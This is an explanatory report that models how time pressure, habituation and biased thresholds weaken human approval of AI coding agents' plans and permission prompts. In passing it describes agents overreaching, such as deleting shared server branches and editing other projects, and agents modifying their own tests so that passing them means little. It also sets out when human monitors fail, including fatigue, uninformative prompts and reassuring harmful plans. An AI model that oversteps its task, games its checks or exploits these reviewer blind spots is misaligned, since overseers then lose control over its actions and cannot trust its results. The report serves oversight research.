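# How time pressure and repeated approvals degrade human judgment of AI-generated plans

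## What a reviewer of an AI-generated plan has to judge

As a safeguard, an AI system can propose what it will do next and have a person, the reviewer, accept or reject the proposal before it acts. Software that acts on a user's behalf relies heavily on this safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined ask the user to approve individual operations during the work.

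Human review is useful only if reviewers reject bad proposals more readily than good ones. Time pressure and repetition can both undermine this. A reviewer with a deadline reads less of each proposal, and one who has approved forty harmless requests in a row may not really read the next. Both problems predate AI, and much of the evidence comes from hospital alerts, browser warnings and patent offices, where the work only partly resembles approving an AI's plan.

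Coding agents are the easiest case to describe because their approval steps are explicit. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times, always with the user's privileges on the machine.

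### One coding task, from request to finished change

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to tidy up a program's login code and "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some stored only on the developer's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a real case of the second request. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

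Claude Code has a plan mode for catching such misunderstandings early. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. The user then faces a plan approval, a single request that covers a whole sequence of intended steps. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, where an automated classifier instead of the user decides whether most risky actions may run; approve it and review each edit by hand; or refuse it and tell the agent what to change. xAI's agent has much the same step, which xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends for unclear or high-impact work but not for obvious fixes.

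In the example, the plan might be to gather the login code into one file, update the parts of the program that call it, run the tests, and delete branches the team has already merged. From this the reviewer can judge whether the agent has understood the request and whether the approach is sensible. But the agent has not yet written the code or the exact commands, so the reviewer can't tell whether "delete merged branches" means removing five local copies or the whole team's branches.

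A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent later did, and one looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. Research by Zhong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that agents follow plans so closely. In 56 of the 290 public reports they collected of agents misusing files, the agent had not followed the user's explicit instructions. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, the text it works from, when the software condensed a long session. An approved plan is part of that same text and can presumably be lost in the same way.

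The choices at plan approval also combine separate questions. A reviewer who approves a plan with auto mode is deciding both that the plan is good and that most of its steps can run without a human looking at them. Reviewers ordinarily ask for a revision by refusing the plan, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous.

A developer who chooses to review by hand gets permission prompts, each a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, they appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Wang and colleagues estimate that a job like reworking a login module can trigger dozens. Users can avoid most of them with an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking about each action, and new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans now start in auto mode.

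The reviewer usually sees only the command itself at a prompt. That may be enough for the branch deletion, because a developer who knows the tool can tell from the command that it reaches the shared server. Zhong and colleagues give an example where the command doesn't reveal the risk: `cargo build`, which is routinely used to compile a program. If one of the program's third-party components is malicious, the build can read the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other machines) and alter the machine's configuration, but the prompt looks the same as it would for a safe build. More time or care would not help the reviewer much, because the prompt doesn't include the information needed to tell the two apart.

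An action can be fully visible to the reviewer and still be wrong. It may overreach, meaning that it goes beyond the task the user gave, while staying within the permissions the user granted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. To catch overreach, a reviewer has to compare each step with the original request, which the approval prompt may not repeat.

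When the work is finished, the developer can read the diff, a listing of every line added or removed. The diff is the most concrete thing the reviewer sees, but it can be far too long. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often relied on test results instead, which are quicker to read. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents may modify their own tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than it seems.

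The diff also omits anything the agent did other than change the code, such as deleting branches on the server or reading a file of passwords. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks. Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

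By this stage, some harm can't be undone. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% ended in total or partial loss. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. The last two figures are probably too low for agent use in general, because harm that nobody notices is rarely reported publicly.

### The four outcomes of a decision

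In this report, a proposal is harmful if the user would refuse it knowing everything it would do. A reviewer can reject a harmful proposal (a catch), approve a harmful one (a miss), approve a safe one, or reject a safe one that the user wanted (a false rejection). The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are harmful.

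The table shows two imaginary reviewers who each judge 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful, a base rate of 1%.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, rejected (catch) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful, approved (miss) | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, rejected (false rejection) | 21 | 29 |
| Safe, approved | 969 | 961 |
| **All approvals** | **970** | **970** |

Reviewers A and B both approve 97% of the plans they see, but A's catch rate is 90% and B's is 10%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who approved every plan without reading it would reach 100%.

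The reason is easy to see in symbols. Write *b* for the base rate, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the share of safe proposals that the reviewer rejects. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *bC* − (1 − *b*)*F*

When *b* is 1%, a reviewer who catches every bad plan has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a reviewer with the same *F* who catches none. A rise in *F* from 2% to 3% lowers the approval rate by almost as much. So neither a high approval rate nor a slightly lower one is enough to show how good a reviewer's judgment is.

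This matters when interpreting approval rates from real products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It says this suggests that many users click through by reflex, but also that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Reviewer A and reviewer B would both have that approval rate, and a log of clicks can't distinguish them because it doesn't record which of the approved commands were harmful.

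Engineers often call these outcomes false negatives (misses) and false positives (false rejections). Anthropic's engineering post uses these terms for the classifier behind auto mode. A quick first filter missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check reduced false rejections to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the first filter would block about 84 safe actions among the 1,000 proposals above to catch nine harmful ones, while the full system would block about four to catch eight. The test set of 52 is small and the judge is a machine, but a human reviewer faces the same kind of tradeoff. When harm is rare, most of the additional proposals that a slightly more suspicious reviewer rejects will be safe.

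### Five ways to approve too much

Reviewer B's record could come about in at least five ways, and from the outside they look alike.

B may have no time to read. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said, of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." The remedy is more time or fewer requests, which should work quickly if B is otherwise able and willing to judge.

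Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, and it can set in without a deadline. Another interviewee worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all similar, and "stopped caring". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. An extra minute per prompt may do little for a reviewer who no longer takes the prompt in, and a request that looks different from the previous fifty might do more.

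B may also read every request, feel a doubt and approve anyway. In that case B can still tell harmful proposals from safe ones as well as before (sensitivity), but needs more suspicion before rejecting one (a higher decision threshold). B has reasons to approve, since rejections stall the agent, and one practitioner complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. If a higher threshold is the cause, B will reject fewer safe proposals as well as fewer harmful ones. If B catches fewer harmful proposals but rejects as many safe ones as before, B has become worse at telling them apart.

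Physical tiredness from long hours or lost sleep can weaken a person's judgment of anything, including a kind of request they have never seen before. It is relieved by rest, not by redesigning the prompt. Tiredness is hard to isolate in surveys. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of "time, fatigue, or information overload", an answer that combines several causes. Similarly, an interviewee who calls reading prompts "exhausting" may be tired or only bored.

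The remaining possibility is justified trust in a system that is usually right. In the same survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, and some interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a mistake can reach. This can be sensible. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and the damage is easy to undo, reading every prompt wastes effort that could go into checking the result. But the trust has to match the action, because a hundred good file edits are little evidence of how an agent will handle deletions on a shared server. For B, who let nine harmful proposals through in 1,000, trust would be justified only if those nine did little damage.

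The causes can also operate together, and confusing them creates practical problems. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past approvals which requests to grant automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than preference. A system that learned from reviewer B would keep repeating B's nine misses.

Two common terms each cover more than one item on this list. The first, approval fatigue, is the loss of scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, whatever the cause. Despite the name, the reviewer doesn't have to be tired, and may instead be habituated or rushing through a growing queue. Researchers who observe approval fatigue still have to explain why it occurred.

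Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. It can affect even the first proposal a reviewer sees. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it among developers working outside their expertise. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it. It's hard to say how much of this is bias, because a developer who doesn't know the language can do little checking of their own, and the interviews did not establish whether the code was wrong. The term fits best when a reviewer could have found an error unaided but accepted it because a machine had proposed it.

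### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models show what follows from assumptions about a reviewer, such as how often a sensible person should reject proposals when harm is rare, but not whether real reviewers behave that way. In experiments, researchers can observe real behavior by planting proposals they know to be harmful and measuring the share that reviewers catch. Randomly assigning people to more or less time, or to more or fewer repetitions, then shows what caused a change in that share. But experiments are artificial, because participants usually risk nothing of their own and often see harmful cases far more frequently than they would at work.

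Workplace records cover many decisions with real stakes, but they seldom show which decisions were correct. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for example, covers 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers judged code changes submitted by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The typical agent change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period in the same projects, which counts against a general drift toward leniency. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with habituation under a growing workload. That may well be right, but reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they had correctly learned that the agents' work was usually sound.

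Surveys and interviews can uncover reasons for a decision that logs don't record, such as a deadline or a doubt that somebody overrode, but they measure performance poorly. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of survey respondents believed that they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Trials of remedies change one working condition, such as whether reviewers must justify a decision in writing, and compare the resulting errors. They come closest to showing employers what to do, but a useful trial has to count false rejections as well as misses, because a remedy can reduce misses by making reviewers more likely to reject any plan, without improving their judgment.

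## Models of how time and thresholds set the errors of approval decisions

A reviewer who approves harmful proposals may be unable to tell them from safe ones, or may see the difference and approve them anyway. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model from psychology, separates these two failures. It assumes the reviewer has already finished reading, so it can't represent time pressure. Psychologists model its effect with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up while a person is still deciding.

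### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

David Green and John Swets gave signal detection theory its standard form in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise that may contain a faint tone and has to answer yes or no. An approval decision has the same structure, with harm in place of the tone and "reject" in place of "yes".

The theory assumes that each proposal arouses a level of suspicion that a single number can express. Harmful proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but a routine command can look more alarming than a dangerous one. In the equal-variance version, suspicion follows one bell curve for safe proposals and another of the same width for harmful ones. If the safe curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the harmful curve is the sensitivity, d′. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. At d′ = 2 the average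 harmful proposal looks more suspicious than about 98% of safe ones.

The reviewer rejects every proposal whose suspicion exceeds a decision threshold, *k*. The catch rate *C* and the share of safe proposals rejected, *F*, follow directly:

*C* = Φ(d′ − *k*)

*F* = Φ(−*k*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Lowering *k* raises both rates, so a reviewer with a fixed d′ can reduce misses only by rejecting more safe proposals.

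Researchers can also calculate d′ and *k* from the two observed rates, as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which concerns people who overlook things in plain sight. If *z* is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*) and *k* = −*z*(*F*). Reviewers A and B from the earlier table both approved 97% of 1,000 proposals. Their thresholds are almost the same, at 2.0 and 1.9, but d′ is about 3.3 for A and 0.6 for B. B is no more lenient than A, but misses nine out of ten harmful proposals because they look much like safe ones to B.

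### The threshold that costs least

Where should a reviewer put the threshold? Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the standard answer, which is to weight the value of each of the four outcomes by how often it occurs and choose the threshold with the best total. The calculation is simpler if only mistakes cost anything. Let *b* be the base rate, and let a miss cost *R* times as much as a false rejection. The average cost per proposal, counted in false rejections, is then:

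cost = *bR*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *b*)*F*

The threshold that minimizes it is:

*k* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = (1 − *b*)/(*bR*)

The first term puts the threshold halfway between the two means. The second raises it when safe proposals are common and lowers it when misses do great harm.

Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection. Then β is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best threshold is 1.34, at which the reviewer catches 74% of harmful proposals and rejects 9% of safe ones. The table compares this reviewer with three others. The last column gives the actual harm from their mistakes, counting each miss as 50 false rejections.

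| Reviewer | Threshold | Catch rate | Safe proposals rejected | Cost per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, best threshold | 1.34 | 74% | 9% | 217 |
| d′ = 1, best threshold | 1.18 | 43% | 12% | 404 |
| d′ = 2, treats a miss as no worse than a false rejection | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 452 |
| Approves everything | none | 0% | 0% | 500 |

The second reviewer misses more than half of the harmful proposals, even with the best possible threshold for a d′ of 1. The third can tell harmful proposals from safe ones as well as the first, but must be far more suspicious before rejecting one. A developer might behave like the third reviewer if every rejection stalls the agent while somebody else would bear the damage from a miss.

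A low catch rate can come from poor discrimination or from a shifted threshold. False rejections help distinguish the two, because the second reviewer rejects 12% of safe proposals and the third almost none. The remedies also differ. The third reviewer needs a reason to take misses more seriously, while the second needs clearer information, more expertise or more time. Persuading the second reviewer to take misses more seriously would do little good, because catching 74% of unsafe proposals with a d′ of 1 means rejecting 37% of safe ones. The total cost would be about 490, hardly better than approving everything.

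The formula also implies that very lenient reviewing is sometimes sensible. If the share of harmful proposals falls to one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the best threshold for a d′ of 2 catches only 31% of them. If the share stays at one in 100 but d′ drops to 0.5, the best threshold catches 13%. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may therefore be responding correctly to prompts that reveal very little, although the review then gives almost no protection.

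Real reviewers may not find the best threshold. People do adjust their threshold when experimenters tell them how likely a signal is, as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* found when people tried to detect faint touches. They adapt less readily to payoffs, according to research reviewed by Lynn and colleagues. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people misplace the threshold when they misjudge the base rate, how bad each kind of error is, or how similar the two categories are.

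Users of AI agents have little opportunity to learn any of these. When one proposal in 100 is harmful, a user has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones in the first 100. Users also notice a false rejection at once because the work stops, whereas the harm from a miss may appear later or never. Users who learn from the mistakes they notice will probably become too ready to approve.

### Applying signal detection to the oversight of AI

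*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds the theory into a broader framework, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. The framework covers whether cues are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. In signal detection terms, a failure at any of these points would lower d′. Gaube and colleagues add that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions also affect interpretation, much as they would shift the threshold.

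*Beyond AI advice* (2026) fitted the equal-variance model to data on people who received advice from an AI. It used only cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's, and compared acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice. Deciding whether to accept such advice is close to approving or rejecting a proposal, but this method requires people to have an answer of their own, and someone reviewing a plan has often not worked out what they would have done instead.

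*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to measure the two kinds of error separately, although its reviewers were language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which violated one of the user's requirements. The customer review that revealed the violation was always visible. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from none to a detailed one that included a claim to have checked the violated requirement.

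Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the errors whichever account they saw, and in 98% of the catches they named the requirement that was actually violated. But the account did affect how they judged correct recommendations. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of them with no account and 96% with the most detailed one, while the rejection rates of two Anthropic models barely changed.

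Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the threshold, with no loss of sensitivity. The data can't fully establish that, because the catch rate was already near 100% and a pure threshold shift would have raised it too little to observe. If false rejections increase while catches appear level, the formula for d′ gives a lower value. The finding that the models became more suspicious is better supported, but it doesn't imply that people would react to detailed explanations in the same way, especially if they are in a hurry and have to look for the contrary evidence themselves.

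### How reading time affects accuracy

Roger Ratcliff, a psychologist, developed the drift-diffusion model to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In an approval decision, the reviewer starts undecided. Each moment of reading adds a little evidence for approval or rejection, mixed with random noise, so the running total fluctuates but tends to move toward the right answer. The reviewer approves when the total reaches an upper bound and rejects when it reaches a lower one.

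The drift rate, μ, measures how quickly useful evidence accumulates, and σ measures the noise. Both bounds lie at a distance *a* from the starting point. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, give general formulas that reduce to these when the starting point is in the middle:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*a*μ/σ²))

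mean decision time = (*a*/μ) × tanh(*a*μ/σ²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from 0. The total response time is the decision time plus the time needed to notice a prompt and press a key.

With μ and σ both equal to 1 and a bound of 1, the reviewer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the bound to 0.5 cuts the average time by about 70%, to 0.23 units, and lowers accuracy to 73%. Doubling it to 2 raises accuracy to 98% but takes 1.93 units. In this speed–accuracy tradeoff, the first gains in accuracy take little time and later ones take more.

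*Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains that instructions to be fast or accurate change the distance between the model's bounds, while a harder task changes the drift rate. Telling a reviewer to be careful can therefore move the bounds apart, while making the plan clearer should raise the drift rate, which improves accuracy and usually saves time. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) shows that, for a given drift rate, the model already reaches a given accuracy in the shortest possible average time, so weighing the same evidence differently would not let the reviewer finish sooner without making more errors.

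The bound is easy to confuse with the decision threshold of signal detection theory. Lowering the bound makes the reviewer settle for less evidence before approving or rejecting, so misses and false rejections both increase. In the example, this reduces the catch rate from 88% to 73% and raises false rejections from 12% to 27%. The d′ calculated from those rates falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Hurry can therefore look like poor discrimination, even when the reviewer could have discriminated well with more time.

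Bogacz and colleagues distinguish decisions that people make in their own time from those they must make at a signal. For a reviewer who has to answer after reading for a fixed time *T*, the two models connect directly:

d′ = 2μ√*T*/σ

The difference between safe and harmful proposals grows in proportion to reading time, while the noise grows with its square root, so d′ also grows with the square root of time. If μ and σ are 1, one unit of reading gives a d′ of 2 and a quarter of a unit gives a d′ of 1. In the earlier cost example, a reviewer with a quarter of the time would catch 43% of harmful proposals instead of 74%, even with the best threshold for the shorter time. This relationship assumes that every moment of reading is equally informative. If the one dangerous step comes at the end of a plan, stopping early could reduce accuracy much more.

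Reviewers sometimes choose to hurry because they earn more by doing so. Goldfarb and colleagues studied tasks in which participants tried to earn as many rewards as possible in a fixed period, and measured success by correct decisions per unit of time. If a reviewer spends one unit of time on other things between proposals, a bound of 1 yields 0.50 correct decisions per unit, and a bound of 0.5 yields 0.59. The lower bound more than doubles mistakes but produces 19% more correct decisions in the same time. If the gap between proposals is three units, a bound of 1 does slightly better. Hurrying is therefore the better strategy when proposals arrive in quick succession, if all correct decisions count equally.

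A count of correct decisions is a poor measure of success when one missed flaw can destroy a shared project. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, discuss an alternative called Bayes risk, which adds the harm from delay to the harm from errors. Under this measure, a reviewer should read longer the more harm errors do relative to delay. But the reviewer who decides how long to read may feel the delay much more than the harm from an error.

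### Expectations and approaching deadlines

Reviewers seldom begin undecided. After many safe proposals, they expect the next one to be safe. The model can represent this expectation by starting the evidence total closer to the approval bound. *Duration discrimination* describes this kind of shift as a bias present before any evidence arrives.

Even a modest bias toward approval matters much more when the reviewer is in a hurry. The table holds drift and noise at 1 and shifts the starting point by 0.25.

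| Bound | Starting point | Catch rate | Safe proposals rejected | Mean time on a safe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 toward approval | 79% | 6% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Middle | 73% | 27% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 toward approval | 46% | 10% | 0.15 |

The lean lowers the catch rate by nine percentage points for the unhurried reviewer and by about 28 for the hurried one. It is the same size in both cases, but it covers half the distance to the hurried reviewer's closer bound, which leaves less room for contrary evidence to change the reviewer's mind. If this model is roughly right, time pressure is most dangerous when reviewers already trust the agent.

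A bias toward approval can still be reasonable. With a bound of 1, a reviewer decides once they are 88% sure. A reviewer who knows that 99% of proposals are safe is surer than that before reading, and would approve without reading if both kinds of error seemed equally bad. Reading is worthwhile only because approving an unsafe proposal is worse than rejecting a safe one.

The bounds may also close in during a single decision. In models with such collapsing bounds, the reviewer accepts weaker evidence the longer the decision takes. With the same drift and noise, a decision is right 88% of the time if made while the bound is still at 1, and 62% of the time if made after it has closed to 0.25. The proposals still undecided at the reviewer's deadline are those with the most mixed evidence, and they get the least reliable judgments.

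Collapsing bounds, which require less evidence as time passes, can be a reasonable way to decide. *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* includes a penalty for waiting to gather one more piece of evidence before deciding. If that penalty rises, for example because colleagues are waiting, it can make sense to decide on less evidence. It can also make sense when proposals vary in clarity, since having already spent a long time on one suggests that more reading will not help. If a plan is both dangerous and unclear, rejecting it or asking for a clearer one may be better than using either a fixed or a collapsing bound.

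These effects make review times hard to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, as a sign that attention may be waning. A falling bound would shorten reviews, but so would a higher drift rate, which could occur if the reviewer has learned where to look. To tell the two apart, an employer would need to find out whether errors had increased, by planting harmful proposals or auditing past approvals.

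The same difficulty affects the attempt in *Habituation at the Gate* to separate habituation from justified trust. Reviewers whose approval of agent code rose more also tended to write fewer comments (a correlation of −0.56). The paper counts this against trust, arguing that trusting reviewers would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That argument fails in the drift-diffusion model, where a starting point nearer approval cuts the reading time for safe proposals from 0.76 to 0.62 units in the table, even when the bounds stay the same.

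### Where reviewing a plan differs from the models

Most tests of the drift-diffusion model use very fast decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* describes as an exception an application to a task that took several seconds per trial. A plan can take minutes to read, so the percentages in the examples above are not forecasts for real reviewers, though the direction of the effects may well carry over.

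A plan also has many steps, and one bad step can make the whole plan harmful. Suppose a reviewer judges each step of a ten-step plan separately, with the d′ of 2 and threshold of 1.34 from the cost example, and rejects the plan if any step exceeds the threshold. If the ten judgments are independent, the reviewer will reject 61% of entirely safe plans. If the reviewer raises the threshold enough to reduce that to 9%, they will catch only about 41% of plans with one harmful step, compared with 74% of harmful single actions. Judging steps one at a time would also miss plans whose steps are harmless separately but harmful together.

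A plan reviewer also has to decide what to look up, such as which branches exist only on the server or what a script contains, whereas in the dots task evidence keeps coming as long as the participant watches. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Two reviewers who spend the same five minutes may gather very different evidence, and one who rereads a reassuring summary may learn nothing new. Time pressure could do harm by keeping reviewers from starting the search at all. The model can reproduce this effect with a lower drift rate but doesn't explain it.

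Some harm isn't visible in the text, as with the malicious `cargo build`. Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse partly to uninformative prompts like this. When a safe and a harmful command look identical, the drift rate is zero, so the reviewer is right half the time whatever the bound. Doubling the bound only quadruples the mean decision time. A reviewer rewarded for each correct decision therefore does best by answering immediately.

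A harmful plan that reads as unusually careful and safe can be worse, because the evidence drifts toward approval. With a drift rate of 1 in the wrong direction, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 lowers the catch rate from 27% to 12%. More reading would make reviewers more confident in the mistake, unless they spent some of the time checking facts outside the plan.

Both models also assume that every proposal is either harmful or safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) collected human judgments of 125 actions by AI agents and found only moderate agreement about which were risky (Fleiss' κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some apparent errors may therefore be differences in how much risk people accept. Harmful proposals also vary in how much damage they do, so giving every miss the same weight ignores the difference between losing a scratch file and losing a company's database.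 Reviewers who adjust their threshold to the stakes of each action may do better overall than their average catch rate suggests.

The examples above also hold drift, bounds and threshold constant across proposals, so the five-hundredth request of the day gets the same scrutiny as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* instead treats each request as using up some of the reviewer's attention.

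## Models of a reviewer whose attention runs down

A long run of requests can weaken review even if each request would be easy to judge alone. The reviewer may decide that careful reading isn't worth the time, or may become less able to read carefully.

### When careful reading costs more than it saves

Computer users have a reputation for being lazy about security, because they choose weak passwords and click past warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are mostly being rational. Everyone who follows a piece of security advice pays for it in time, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims gain anything. If an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming one by Δ*p*, following it makes sense only if:

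yearly cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented every such attack would save time overall only if following it took each user less than about one second a day. For phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords, Herley put the share of victims at 0.37% a year. At ten hours per victim, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

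The same arithmetic applies to permission prompts. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful and careful reading takes 30 seconds, a reviewer spends about 17 hours reading for every harmful prompt that appears. A reviewer who catches 74% of the harmful prompts spends more than 22 hours for each one caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the typical harmful command would do.

Developers have less reason to read prompts if somebody else would bear the damage. Similarly, Herley noted that banks absorbed nearly all the money lost to online fraud, which gave users even less reason to take precautions.

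The reading time per harmful prompt averages 17 hours, but it can vary widely between kinds of prompts. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts, such as those that delete files or reach the network, include nine-tenths of the harmful ones. Reading only that tenth takes less than two hours per harmful prompt, while reading the rest takes 150. Herley likewise recommended ranking security advice by importance instead of abandoning it. His argument therefore supports asking for approval less often more strongly than it supports not asking at all.

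Herley estimated costs but did not observe users weighing them, and users who had merely become habituated to warnings would ignore them too. He compared users' attention to a common pasture that advice-givers overgraze, but his formula includes only the time another prompt takes and not any harm it does to how well users read later prompts.

### A simulated reviewer with a limited capacity

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulated that effect for AI agents. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cutoff run automatically, and the guard escalates the others to a human reviewer. Lowering the cutoff escalates more actions.

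Turan wrote labels for 125 actions: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. The simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first *C* requests. After that, the probability of stopping one falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2. At request number ℓ it is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

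With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer is certain to stop a dangerous action at the 25th request, but has only a 50% chance of stopping one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different cutoffs and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
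|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best setting. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would stop all 83, so the best setting escalates less than everything only because the model assumes fatigue. Each safe request pushes later requests back a place, where the reviewer is less likely to stop the dangerous ones.

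Fatigue produces this result only if the guard is good at picking out dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, two of which are harmful and equally likely to come at any point. The table applies Turan's formula with a capacity of 25.

| What the reviewer sees | Number of requests | Average chance of stopping a harmful request the reviewer sees | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
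| Everything | 200 | 38% | 38% |
| A good guard's selection (90% of harmful requests, 20% of safe ones) | about 41 | 93% | 84% |
| A random fifth | 40 | 94% | 19% |

The good guard more than doubles the catch rate. Random selection leaves the reviewer just as fresh but halves the catch rate, because most harmful requests never reach them. With random selection, escalating more requests always catches more harmful ones in this model, however tired the reviewer becomes.

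The order of requests also matters. A reviewer who could start with the riskiest requests would lose nothing by continuing to the end of the list, since even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions. But an agent asks for permission as each action comes up, so the reviewer can't sort the requests by risk beforehand. Order probably affected Turan's figures. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly, about 52% of them would have gotten through under full escalation with a capacity of 25, according to the formula. The reported figure is 57%, which suggests that more of them came late.

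No people took part in the simulation, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data. The three raters whose agreement was 0.52 were personas played by a language model, not the human judges described earlier. The 125 actions include many deliberately difficult cases, and their labels are one author's opinion. The 52 actions that "needed approval" are a particular problem. A careful reviewer might rightly approve many of them, but the simulation counts every such approval as a dangerous action getting through.

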